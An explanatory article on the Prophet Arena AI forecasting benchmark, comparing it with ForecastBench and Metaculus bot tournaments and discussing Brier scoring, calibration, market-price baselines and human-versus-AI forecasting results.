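# Prophet Arena and how it compares with other AI forecasting benchmarks

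## What Prophet Arena tests and how it was received

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that compares how well large language models forecast real events that have not happened yet. Haifeng Xu's SIGMA Lab at the University of Chicago launched it in August 2025. The lab's software takes questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, collects probabilities from each model, and scores the models once the outcomes are known. Several other groups run AI forecasting tests, which differ a good deal in their questions and in whom they compare the models with.

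Testing AI models on future events prevents the answers from leaking. Language models train on so much text that the questions in any fixed test tend to end up in it, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. "Unless you can bend time, you'll never overfit the future," Xu said in the University of Chicago's write-up of the project. Overfitting here means learning the answers to a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. Xu was also bothered that measures of AI ability disagreed. Models that did well in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses they prefer, did badly on hard written exams.

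### How to score a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 80 cents, traders as a group are treating the chance as about 80%, so the price can serve as a probability. Kalshi groups its contracts, and Prophet Arena's terms reflect that grouping. An event is the overall question, such as who will win the NBA championship, and each market under it is one yes-or-no proposition, such as the Boston Celtics winning.

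Counting how many forecasts come out right is a poor way to grade them, because it can give an accurate probability and an overconfident one the same score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the benchmark, illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. If they have to pick a side, both pick yes and have a 60% chance of being right, even though Alice's probability is exactly correct and Bob's is far too high.

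The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Bob's forecast scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.40. Alice's scores 0.16 with probability 0.6 and 0.36 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.24. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

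Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so Alice, who knows the exact odds, beats a person who knows nothing by 0.01. Excellent and useless forecasts get almost the same score on questions that are close to toss-ups, and nearly everyone scores well on lopsided ones. A Brier score therefore means little unless you know how hard the questions were. To account for this, Yang and colleagues add a market baseline, a hypothetical forecaster whose probability is always the Kalshi price at the time of the forecast.

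Prophet Arena also measures calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It sorts all forecasts into ten bands, compares the average forecast in each band with the share of those markets that resolved to yes, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. A forecaster can have a low calibration error and still forecast poorly. Suppose two markets have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If Alice forecasts 1 and 0, her expected Brier score is 0.10 and her calibration error is 0.1. If Bob forecasts 0.5 for both, his calibration is perfect, because half of such markets resolve to yes. But his forecasts don't distinguish between the two markets, and his expected Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than Alice's.

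Prophet Arena also reports calibration because forecasts that are usually right can still be risky to bet on. A forecaster who only ever says 0 or 1 and is nearly always right will have an excellent Brier score. But a cautious investor who takes those forecasts at face value will stake everything each time and eventually lose it all. A less confident forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities would have led the investor to hold some money back.

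### From a Kalshi question to a score

At midnight UTC each day, the software draws 20 unresolved events from Kalshi. It favours heavily traded events and recurring formats, and tries to balance subjects. A language model with web access then searches for relevant news and collects titles, snippets, dates and links. The search model was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in every experiment in the paper. The software adds the latest Kalshi prices and gives the same material to every model being tested, so each model sees the market price its forecast will be compared with.

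Each model returns a probability for every market in the event, plus a short written rationale that is recorded but doesn't count towards the score.

The models forecast the same event several times, and each new forecast falls halfway between the previous one and the close. An event that closes in 16 days would get forecasts at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days out, and so on down to a minimum gap. Each round uses a new search and updated prices. This schedule concentrates forecasts near the close, when most of the relevant information is already public.

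After an event resolves, the software averages the Brier scores of its markets, and then averages across events. Without the first step, an event with a hundred possible winners would count a hundred times as much as a yes-or-no question.

### What the 2025 results showed

For the paper, Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025 and contained 72,136 markets. Roughly three-quarters of the events were from sport. The researchers scored 23 models, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately, and picked five to represent the range.

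| Forecaster | Brier score (95% interval) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (± 0.006) | 0.042 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 (± 0.006) | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (± 0.005) | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (± 0.006) | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (± 0.007) | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (± 0.008) | 0.060 |

GPT-5 beat the market's score by 0.003, which is half the margin of error on either score, so this result doesn't show that either is the better forecaster. GPT-5's two lower reasoning settings scored 0.187 and 0.188, and no other model scored below the market. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.303, noticeably worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

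The models look better on calibration, where 18 of the 23 had a smaller error than the market. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest error, 0.030. Yang and colleagues attribute much of its advantage over the weakest model to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, which are very common and which o3 almost always got right.

The averages don't show how accuracy changed over time. Several of the leading models scored better than the market far ahead of resolution. Every forecaster improved as resolution approached, but the market improved fastest and was the most accurate near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at drawing on broad background knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster when news breaks. The traders' advantage can be extreme in sport because some markets stay open during the game, so a price in the second half reflects the score so far, while the model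 is working from a packet of search results.

The researchers excluded every forecast from the last three hours before resolution because, they argue, such forecasts test access to live information, which the shared packet holds fixed, rather than the ability to reason. That seems fair for a benchmark of reasoning. But the cut also removes the period when the market does best, so the headline comparison of 0.184 with 0.187 probably favors the models more than a comparison over a market's whole life would.

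These results cover models from 2025, and the live leaderboard has since changed. By March 2026, Foresight V3 ranked first, Google's Gemini 3 Pro second and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 third, according to Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting*. Lightning Rod makes Foresight V3 and sells tools for training forecasting models.

### The authors' case for another benchmark

There were already live forecasting benchmarks when Prophet Arena appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting methods, runs ForecastBench. Zeng et al. (2026), in *FutureX*, describe a live test of 25 models and agents, some of which run their own searches and use outside tools. The company Together AI published FutureBench, and MIRAI is an earlier test of language-model agents on events that had already happened. Yang and colleagues compare the five on features they consider important:

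| Benchmark | Live events | Probabilities | Forecasts at several times | Separable stages | Betting returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRAI | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ForecastBench | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| FutureBench | yes | no | no | no | no |
| FutureX | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Prophet Arena | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A benchmark usually meets every criterion in a table its own authors designed, so the table is best read as showing what they consider important. The argument against FutureX and FutureBench is strong, because Alice and Bob tie if they only have to give the most likely answer.

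Prophet Arena's case for improving on ForecastBench is much narrower, and the paper is inconsistent about it. Yang and colleagues list ForecastBench in one passage among studies that ask for a definite outcome and grade its accuracy. But in their table they list it as using probabilities, and elsewhere they note that it uses the Brier score. The table is right, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes ForecastBench as scoring forecasts with an index built on the Brier score and adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Prophet Arena therefore adds only the features in the table's last two columns, which are a measure of what bets on the forecasts would have earned and a forecasting process whose parts researchers can study separately.

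Because Prophet Arena's stages are separate, the researchers can change one while keeping the others fixed. On a sample of 100 events, they reworded the prompt in three ways, and Brier scores changed by about 0.01 at most. They then asked each model ten times for a yes-or-no answer and used the share of yeses as its probability. This produced much worse forecasts. GPT-5's Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.239, close to the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

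In another experiment, the researchers tested what models remembered about 100 Kalshi events from before the models' training data ended. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. In one of the subtler errors, Gemini correctly named the number one song in the US on 13 July 2023 but relied on the chart dated 15 July. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how much such errors damage forecasts of new events.

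Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5, and its grades were close to those of human raters on 170 forecasts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied at 3.66 for extracting evidence from sources, but GPT-5 led by 4.14 to 3.19 for combining that evidence into an argument. They conclude that further progress depends mainly on better reasoning and less on better access to information. This conclusion may partly reflect the test's design, since every model read the same packet and had little opportunity to find better information than the others.

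Giving every model the same packet allows a clean comparison, but it means Prophet Arena doesn't test how well models find information, which is a large part of forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists repeated, self-directed searching among the best-supported ways to improve an AI forecaster. A model that ranks first with GPT-4o's search results might not rank first when it does its own research, which is closer to what FutureX tests.

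### Press, peer review and industry

Early press coverage was ambivalent about the results. Harvey (2025), in *Can AI Predict the Future?*, a short piece for the technology site eWeek on 27 August, called them "humbling" but mostly listed successes. The best of these was a football bet. The market gave Toronto FC an 11% chance of winning a match, while OpenAI's o3-mini estimated 30%. Toronto won, and a $1 bet on the team would have returned about $9. The University of Chicago used the same match as an example of a model finding an advantage over the market.

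One upset is very weak evidence of an edge. o3-mini gave Toronto only a 30% chance of winning, and bets on its forecasts lost money overall across the 1,367 events in the later paper. Harvey's other observations were better supported: the most accurate model was not the most profitable one, and models with the same information disagreed widely. For example, Qwen 3 gave a 75% chance that AI regulation would become US federal law, while Llama 4 Maverick gave 35%. Harvey also noted that the leaderboard had no Anthropic models, which the October paper later included.

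Boris Power, head of applied research at OpenAI, called Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked and will stay relevant for decades," according to the University of Chicago. If hacking means memorising the answers, no test on unresolved events can be hacked, so this is also true of ForecastBench and FutureX. But a program can still score well on Prophet Arena without much skill. One that copied the Kalshi price in its packet would have come third out of 24 in the October 2025 table.

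Yang and colleagues posted *LLM-as-a-Prophet* on 20 October 2025 and revised it on 21 December. According to ML Anthology's index of the proceedings, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. The preprint's abstract begins with forecasting as a human pursuit that matters to finance and economics, whereas the conference abstract begins with the problems that leaked answers cause for older tests.

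Other researchers have started to build on the benchmark. *ForeDreamer* (2026), a paper on giving forecasting agents a memory that improves with experience, tests its system on 1,200 Prophet Arena questions in eight categories. These questions had already resolved, which makes experiments quick, but models could have seen the outcomes in training or could find them by searching, a problem Xu built the benchmark to avoid. The preprint *Beyond Brier* credits Prophet Arena and a system called the AIA Forecaster with the idea of scoring forecasts relative to the market. It also reports that one measure of what a forecaster adds to the market price was too noisy to rank forecasters, with a reliability of 0.22 between two halves of the data, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

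Lightning Rod has made the most commercial use of the leaderboard. Its *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* repeats Power's remark and argues that the ranking reflects reasoning ability because every model gets identical context. It also explains the training method, in which software writes questions from old news articles, looks up the answers in later ones, and rewards the model for probabilities that score well. An earlier version of the model had led the sports leaderboard over 2,041 events. The company advertises the first-place ranking at the top of its marketing page and stresses that the model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the ones it beat.

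It is interesting that Foresight V3, a small model trained for forecasting, can compete with the largest general ones, and the live format makes the result hard to dismiss as memorisation. But a rank doesn't show the size of a lead, and in the October 2025 table 0.005 separated first place from seventh. Lightning Rod also suggests that its training teaches the model cause and effect, which a leaderboard position can't show. The result also changes what the leaderboard measures, because the University of Chicago had presented Prophet Arena as something like an IQ test for language models, a test of general-purpose forecasting without specialised fine-tuning, and Foresight V3 was trained specifically for this kind of task.

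### What forecasters said

Professional forecasters have said very little about Prophet Arena by name. Metaculus's synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026*, mentions only that Lightning Rod's earlier model led in sport on Prophet Arena, and does not evaluate the benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute appears to have published no assessment of it.

Good Judgment, the company that identifies and employs superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), has directed its criticism at ForecastBench, in a detailed critique titled *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Its complaints about question types and human baselines would need fresh evidence before they could be applied to Prophet Arena. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's Warren Hatch calls ForecastBench the only leaderboard that compares AI with superforecasters, which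 implies that Prophet Arena does not.

Prophet Arena has drawn little public comment, probably because it has no panel of human forecasters, and the public argument has mostly been about whether AI can match the best ones. Its only human comparison is the Kalshi price. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) declared in November that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and a Metaculus tournament. Metaculus compares bots with its paid Pro Forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a near tie.

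## Comparing AI with skilled human forecasters: ForecastBench and Metaculus

Skilled forecasters can sometimes beat a prediction market, so a Kalshi price is not a measure of how well they would have done on the same question. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with Polymarket, another prediction market, on 16 races the day before the election. The superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. This is weak evidence, because Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters and Senate results tend to be correlated. But if the pattern holds more widely, an AI that ties with the market could still be worse than the best human forecasters.

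A direct comparison gives people and models the same questions at the same time. This is expensive, so the two benchmarks that attempt it save money in different ways. ForecastBench recruited superforecasters once, in 2024, and has extrapolated from their answers since. Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters every season, but for only about 100 questions.

### Early comparisons

The first studies mostly compared models with ordinary crowds, which are easier to match than skilled forecasters. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on another AI forecasting benchmark. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news, reasoned in a structured way, and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. That same year, Schoenegger and other colleagues pooled forecasts from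 twelve models and couldn't distinguish their combined accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, but the study had only about 30 questions.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions from 2024 and compared them with experts whom Metaculus had paid to forecast. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 (lower is better), which was better than the crowd's 0.149 in Halawi's study, although the questions were different. Lu concludes that the experts, who scored 0.0225, were still far ahead.

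That last comparison is invalid because it sets the experts' median score against o3's mean. The experts' median across 157 questions is 0.0225, the score for putting 85% on the right answer, while o3's mean includes its bad misses. The experts' mean in the same table is 0.157, which is worse than o3's, but they answered fewer than half of o3's questions, so this doesn't show that o3 was better. Experts were probably ahead at the time, but the good evidence for that comes from the live benchmarks.

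### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are market questions and half are dataset questions, and the two halves count equally towards the overall score. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with economic statistics, share prices, data from Wikipedia and similar sources. A typical one asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average.

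For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had 39 superforecasters spend nine days in 2024 on a pool of 200 questions, with 20 assigned to each at random. Roughly halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the benchmark uses the median. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

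Models have since moved on to new questions, while the superforecasters' answers have stayed the same. Raw Brier scores can't bridge that gap, because they depend on how hard the questions are. ForecastBench therefore estimates the difficulty of each question. For market questions it uses the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which in its basic form is:

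score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + noise

The model estimates all of these together, which is possible only because different forecasters' questions overlap. GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depends entirely on other AI models that link the two sets of questions.

This chain could be biased because the basic version of such a model assumes that each forecaster's ability stays constant, while a language model's knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which models got worse as their training data aged. If the linking models declined in the same way, the later questions would look harder than they really were, and newer models would get too much credit. The size of this effect is unclear.

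### From a clear gap to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. GPT-4.5 did well partly by copying market prices it had been given.

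The institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. The best model score was then 0.102, from a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which is no better than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. These figures imply that the gap narrowed because the superforecasters' adjusted score rose to about 0.085, even though they had made no new forecasts. Adjusted scores can shift as more questions resolve, so small changes in the gap don't mean much.

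Superforecasters had a large lead on market questions in April, when Good Judgment reported scores of about 0.039 for them and 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). That lead was gone by July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecaster median.

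The claim of overall parity is based on statistical tests. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of 0.14. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

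### Is the human sample fair?

Good Judgment replied within weeks with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. It also argues that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do best in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its points are good.

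The institute concedes the main weakness in its July caveats, which state that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. An old sample isn't necessarily unfair, since people's forecasting skill may not have changed much in two years, but their tools have. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. Superforecasters working today, with much better assistants, might forecast more accurately than they did in 2024.

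The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is only partly right, because the experiment had a group stage. But Good Judgment typically assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, about twice ForecastBench's average, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 median is therefore probably noticeably less accurate than the best forecasts a team of superforecasters can produce.

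Good Judgment also objects to the questions themselves. It thinks some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are effectively dataset questions, and it would prefer questions that decision-makers have asked for. This objection matters a lot for judging whether AI can replace a consultancy, but less for judging only who is more accurate on ForecastBench's questions.

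A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the test was unfair to AI because it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The criticism was reasonable for the October 2025 results, but it applies much less to the leading entries since then. xAI's January entry averaged eight forecasts from Grok, and Cassi's combined several models. Eight forecasts from one model probably share more mistakes than eight people's would, so xAI's averaging may still help less than a human crowd does.

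New human forecasts would resolve much of this. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment has warned that forecasts from another round with the same design would also go out of date.

### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by hiring human forecasters each season. Its tournament series, originally called AI Benchmarking and now FutureEval, lets developers enter bots for prize money. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

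The main comparison is between two teams. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions that count. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team gave probability b to what actually happened and the Pro team gave it p, the head-to-head score is:

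100 × ln(b / p)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots gave 60% to the true outcome and the Pros gave 66%, the score is −9.5. An average of −20 means the bots' probability for the true outcome was typically about 18% lower than the Pros', and −1.25 means about 1% lower. These percentages are approximate because numeric questions use a related formula. The scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily, because the logarithm falls steeply as a team's probability for the true outcome approaches zero.

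| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given | 0.935 |

The bots did not visibly gain on the Pros in the first four seasons, but then nearly caught up in less than a year. In July, Good Judgment could still say that Metaculus's Pros had won every season by a large margin. It could no longer say so after the spring analysis appeared on 2 September.

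The summer result looks even closer, but it is less precise. A score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, wider than in the spring, so either the Pros or the bots could still have a modest advantage. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won.

### Why the best individuals are still human

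Wilson found that four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in the summer, even though the two teams were practically level. Nine of the ten had done so in the spring.

These results are compatible because combining forecasts removes some of the bots' individual mistakes. Suppose three bots forecast an event that happens, and two say about 80% while the third misreads an article and says 20%. The median is still about 80%. If a different bot makes the mistake each time, the mistakes will hurt every bot's record but not the team's. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts also helps the Pros, but it helps them less if they make fewer large errors.

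Adding more bots eventually makes the team worse, because the extra ones are weaker. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

The individual ranking also adds up points across questions, which puts bots that miss some at a disadvantage. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average score among the top 20 but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, since someone is more likely to be misplaced by luck when many individuals are ranked. The best individual forecaster can be human even if a group of bots is about as good as a group of Pros, and the group result matters more to anyone who can afford to run several bots.

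ForecastBench and Metaculus both show that the gap between AI and skilled human forecasters is now small. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone, because the two have largely different weaknesses. ForecastBench has many questions, but its human forecasts are old. Metaculus has new human forecasts but few questions, most of them short-term.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

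Superforecasters expected something like this, but later. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Many superforecasters doubted that beating the baseline would mean much, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One superforecaster noted that if you test enough systems, one of them will eventually pass by chance.

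Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, argued in 2025 that top human forecasters were still well ahead of any language model on social and political questions. In August, de Neufville (2026) reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, while disclosing work with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots. De Neufville considers such tournaments more exhibitions than rigorous tests.

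De Neufville now thinks human judgement matters less because people often use it as a shortcut for analysis that would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs. He still sees agents misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections, but people do all of these things too.

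In July, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the best people and bots were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else. By November, he had concluded that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The July post also discusses a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because people already forecast nearly as well as randomness allows. Parity is consistent with that prediction, but a large and lasting AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute it.

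Much of what people want from forecasts remains untested. A conditional forecast says how likely one thing is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on these about a year before Alexander's November post, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and they expected a new benchmark to measure this better within a few months.

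Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a correct conditional forecast could link their victory to a weak economy they didn't cause. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting developments in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Alexander lists this forecast among their failures.

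## Market prices as a baseline

Prophet Arena's claims about how good the models are depend on Kalshi's prices. Yang and colleagues argue that a price pools the knowledge of many traders, who have a reason to be careful because they have money at stake. They add that the price also reflects how hard a question is at a given moment, since the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before the end. They conclude that a model that beats the price has a "genuine predictive advantage over the aggregated human consensus".

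Market prices work reasonably well as a baseline for busy markets and less well for quiet ones. A bigger problem is that the models see the price before they forecast.

### How much a Kalshi price means

Economists have a good theoretical reason to trust prediction markets, but they worked it out for automated market makers, in which software sells contracts according to a formula. Traders with a better forecast make the most money in these markets by trading until the price equals that forecast. Kalshi instead runs an order book, which matches buyers' offers with sellers'. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Xu's lab, notes that informed forecasters routinely lose money on such exchanges. If so, the people who could correct a wrong price have less reason to do it.

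Order-book prices are also hard to interpret when few people are trading. In March 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether the quarterback Kirk Cousins would stay with the Atlanta Falcons or retire. Yes cost 78 cents and No cost 83 cents. Buying No at 83 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 17 cents, so the prices implied a probability between 17% and 78%. Prophet Arena scales the two prices so that they add up to 1, which here would give 48%, but there is little reason to think traders believed that figure.

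In another case, Kalshi priced more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January at 98 cents, although only 0.48 inches had fallen by the 23rd. Its prices also implied that more than three inches was more likely than more than two, which is impossible. The final total was below two inches. Gu and colleagues picked both cases because a model had profited from them, so the cases don't show how common such prices are. Prophet Arena favours heavily traded events, but its events in the 2025 dataset averaged about 53 markets each, and a heavily traded event can include many markets that hardly anyone trades.

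The price is also an imperfect gauge of difficulty. If an event's true probability is 60% and its price is 50 cents, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the market has 0.25. The market's score includes the traders' error, so the question looks slightly harder than it is, though this matters little when prices are accurate.

### What the models do with the price

A program can match the market without any forecasting skill by copying the prices in its packet. In the 2025 results, 21 of the 23 models ranked below the market price they were given, so they would have done better by copying it.

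In markets that resolved to yes, Yang and colleagues found that the models mostly followed the market price but were less confident than the traders. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain probability even when the price was close to $1. The models also disagreed a lot with each other, including closely related models such as Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick.

To see how much each kind of information helped, the researchers had models forecast the same 100 events with prices and news, with prices alone, with news alone, and with neither. Average Brier scores were best with both and worst with neither. Prices alone did almost as well on average as both together, although the results varied more. Adding news to prices seemed to help more in politics than in sport.

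Giving every model the same packet keeps differences in search skill out of the scores, whether or not the packet includes market prices. A packet of news alone would make the comparison with the market much easier to interpret. The best argument for including prices is probably that anyone making a serious forecast would look them up.

If models see market prices, one that copies the price can get the same Brier score as one that adds information. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.65 and a price of 70 cents. A copier forecasts 0.70, and an independent model, which hasn't seen the price, forecasts 0.60. Both are off by 0.05, so both have an expected score of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.05² = 0.23. But averaging the independent forecast with the price gives 0.65, which matches the true probability and lowers the expected score to 0.2275. Averaging the copier's forecast with the price gives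 0.70 again, so the copier adds no information for anyone who already knows the price.

### Copying on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has the same problem. On market questions, entrants receive the price from the day the Forecasting Research Institute built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Outside teams may also look up a newer price. The superforecasters also got prices in 2024, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

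*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on an online forum in August, calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the supplied market price. ForecastBench publishes its scores as an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score 70.93. The superforecaster median was 4.67 points higher and Cassi AI's system was 5.67 points higher, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were level with the copying score or below it.

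The post's headline figure is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. But this count uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which ForecastBench uses for scoring. That price is somewhat more accurate than the one in the prompts (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). So the 442 entries didn't necessarily lose to what Dominus calls "the price they were handed", though the leaderboard count suggests that most did.

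Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested on their own. Dominus thinks it is fair to skip the correction for multiple comparisons for these two because other people had already singled them out. That makes sense for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start, but is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because of its results on the same leaderboard.

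The most direct evidence on copying comes from the institute's own baseline models, which answer the same questions with and without the market price. Across 30 runs, their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price. These models lack the tools that outside teams can use, so the best entries might do much better without prices than the baseline models did.

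Some outside entries made forecasts very close to market prices. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any good forecaster would often be close to the price. Dominus therefore does not treat a close match as proof of copying.

The analysis also tests whether the market price is a fair measure of difficulty. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, which is fair only if forecasters do equally well against the market on easy and hard questions. The average entry does best against the market when the price is near 50%. Its score relative to the market differs by 0.035 between those questions and the near-certain ones, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so an entry's score depends partly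 on which questions it got. But adjusting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the due-date price is the right reference for tournament entrants because they have tools and supporting software. The institute had already reported in its original paper that seeing prices helps models, and it publishes a separate leaderboard for forecasts made without prices. It told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard, which seems a pity because the leaderboard is the easiest place to see what models can do unaided.

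### Why accurate forecasts can lose money

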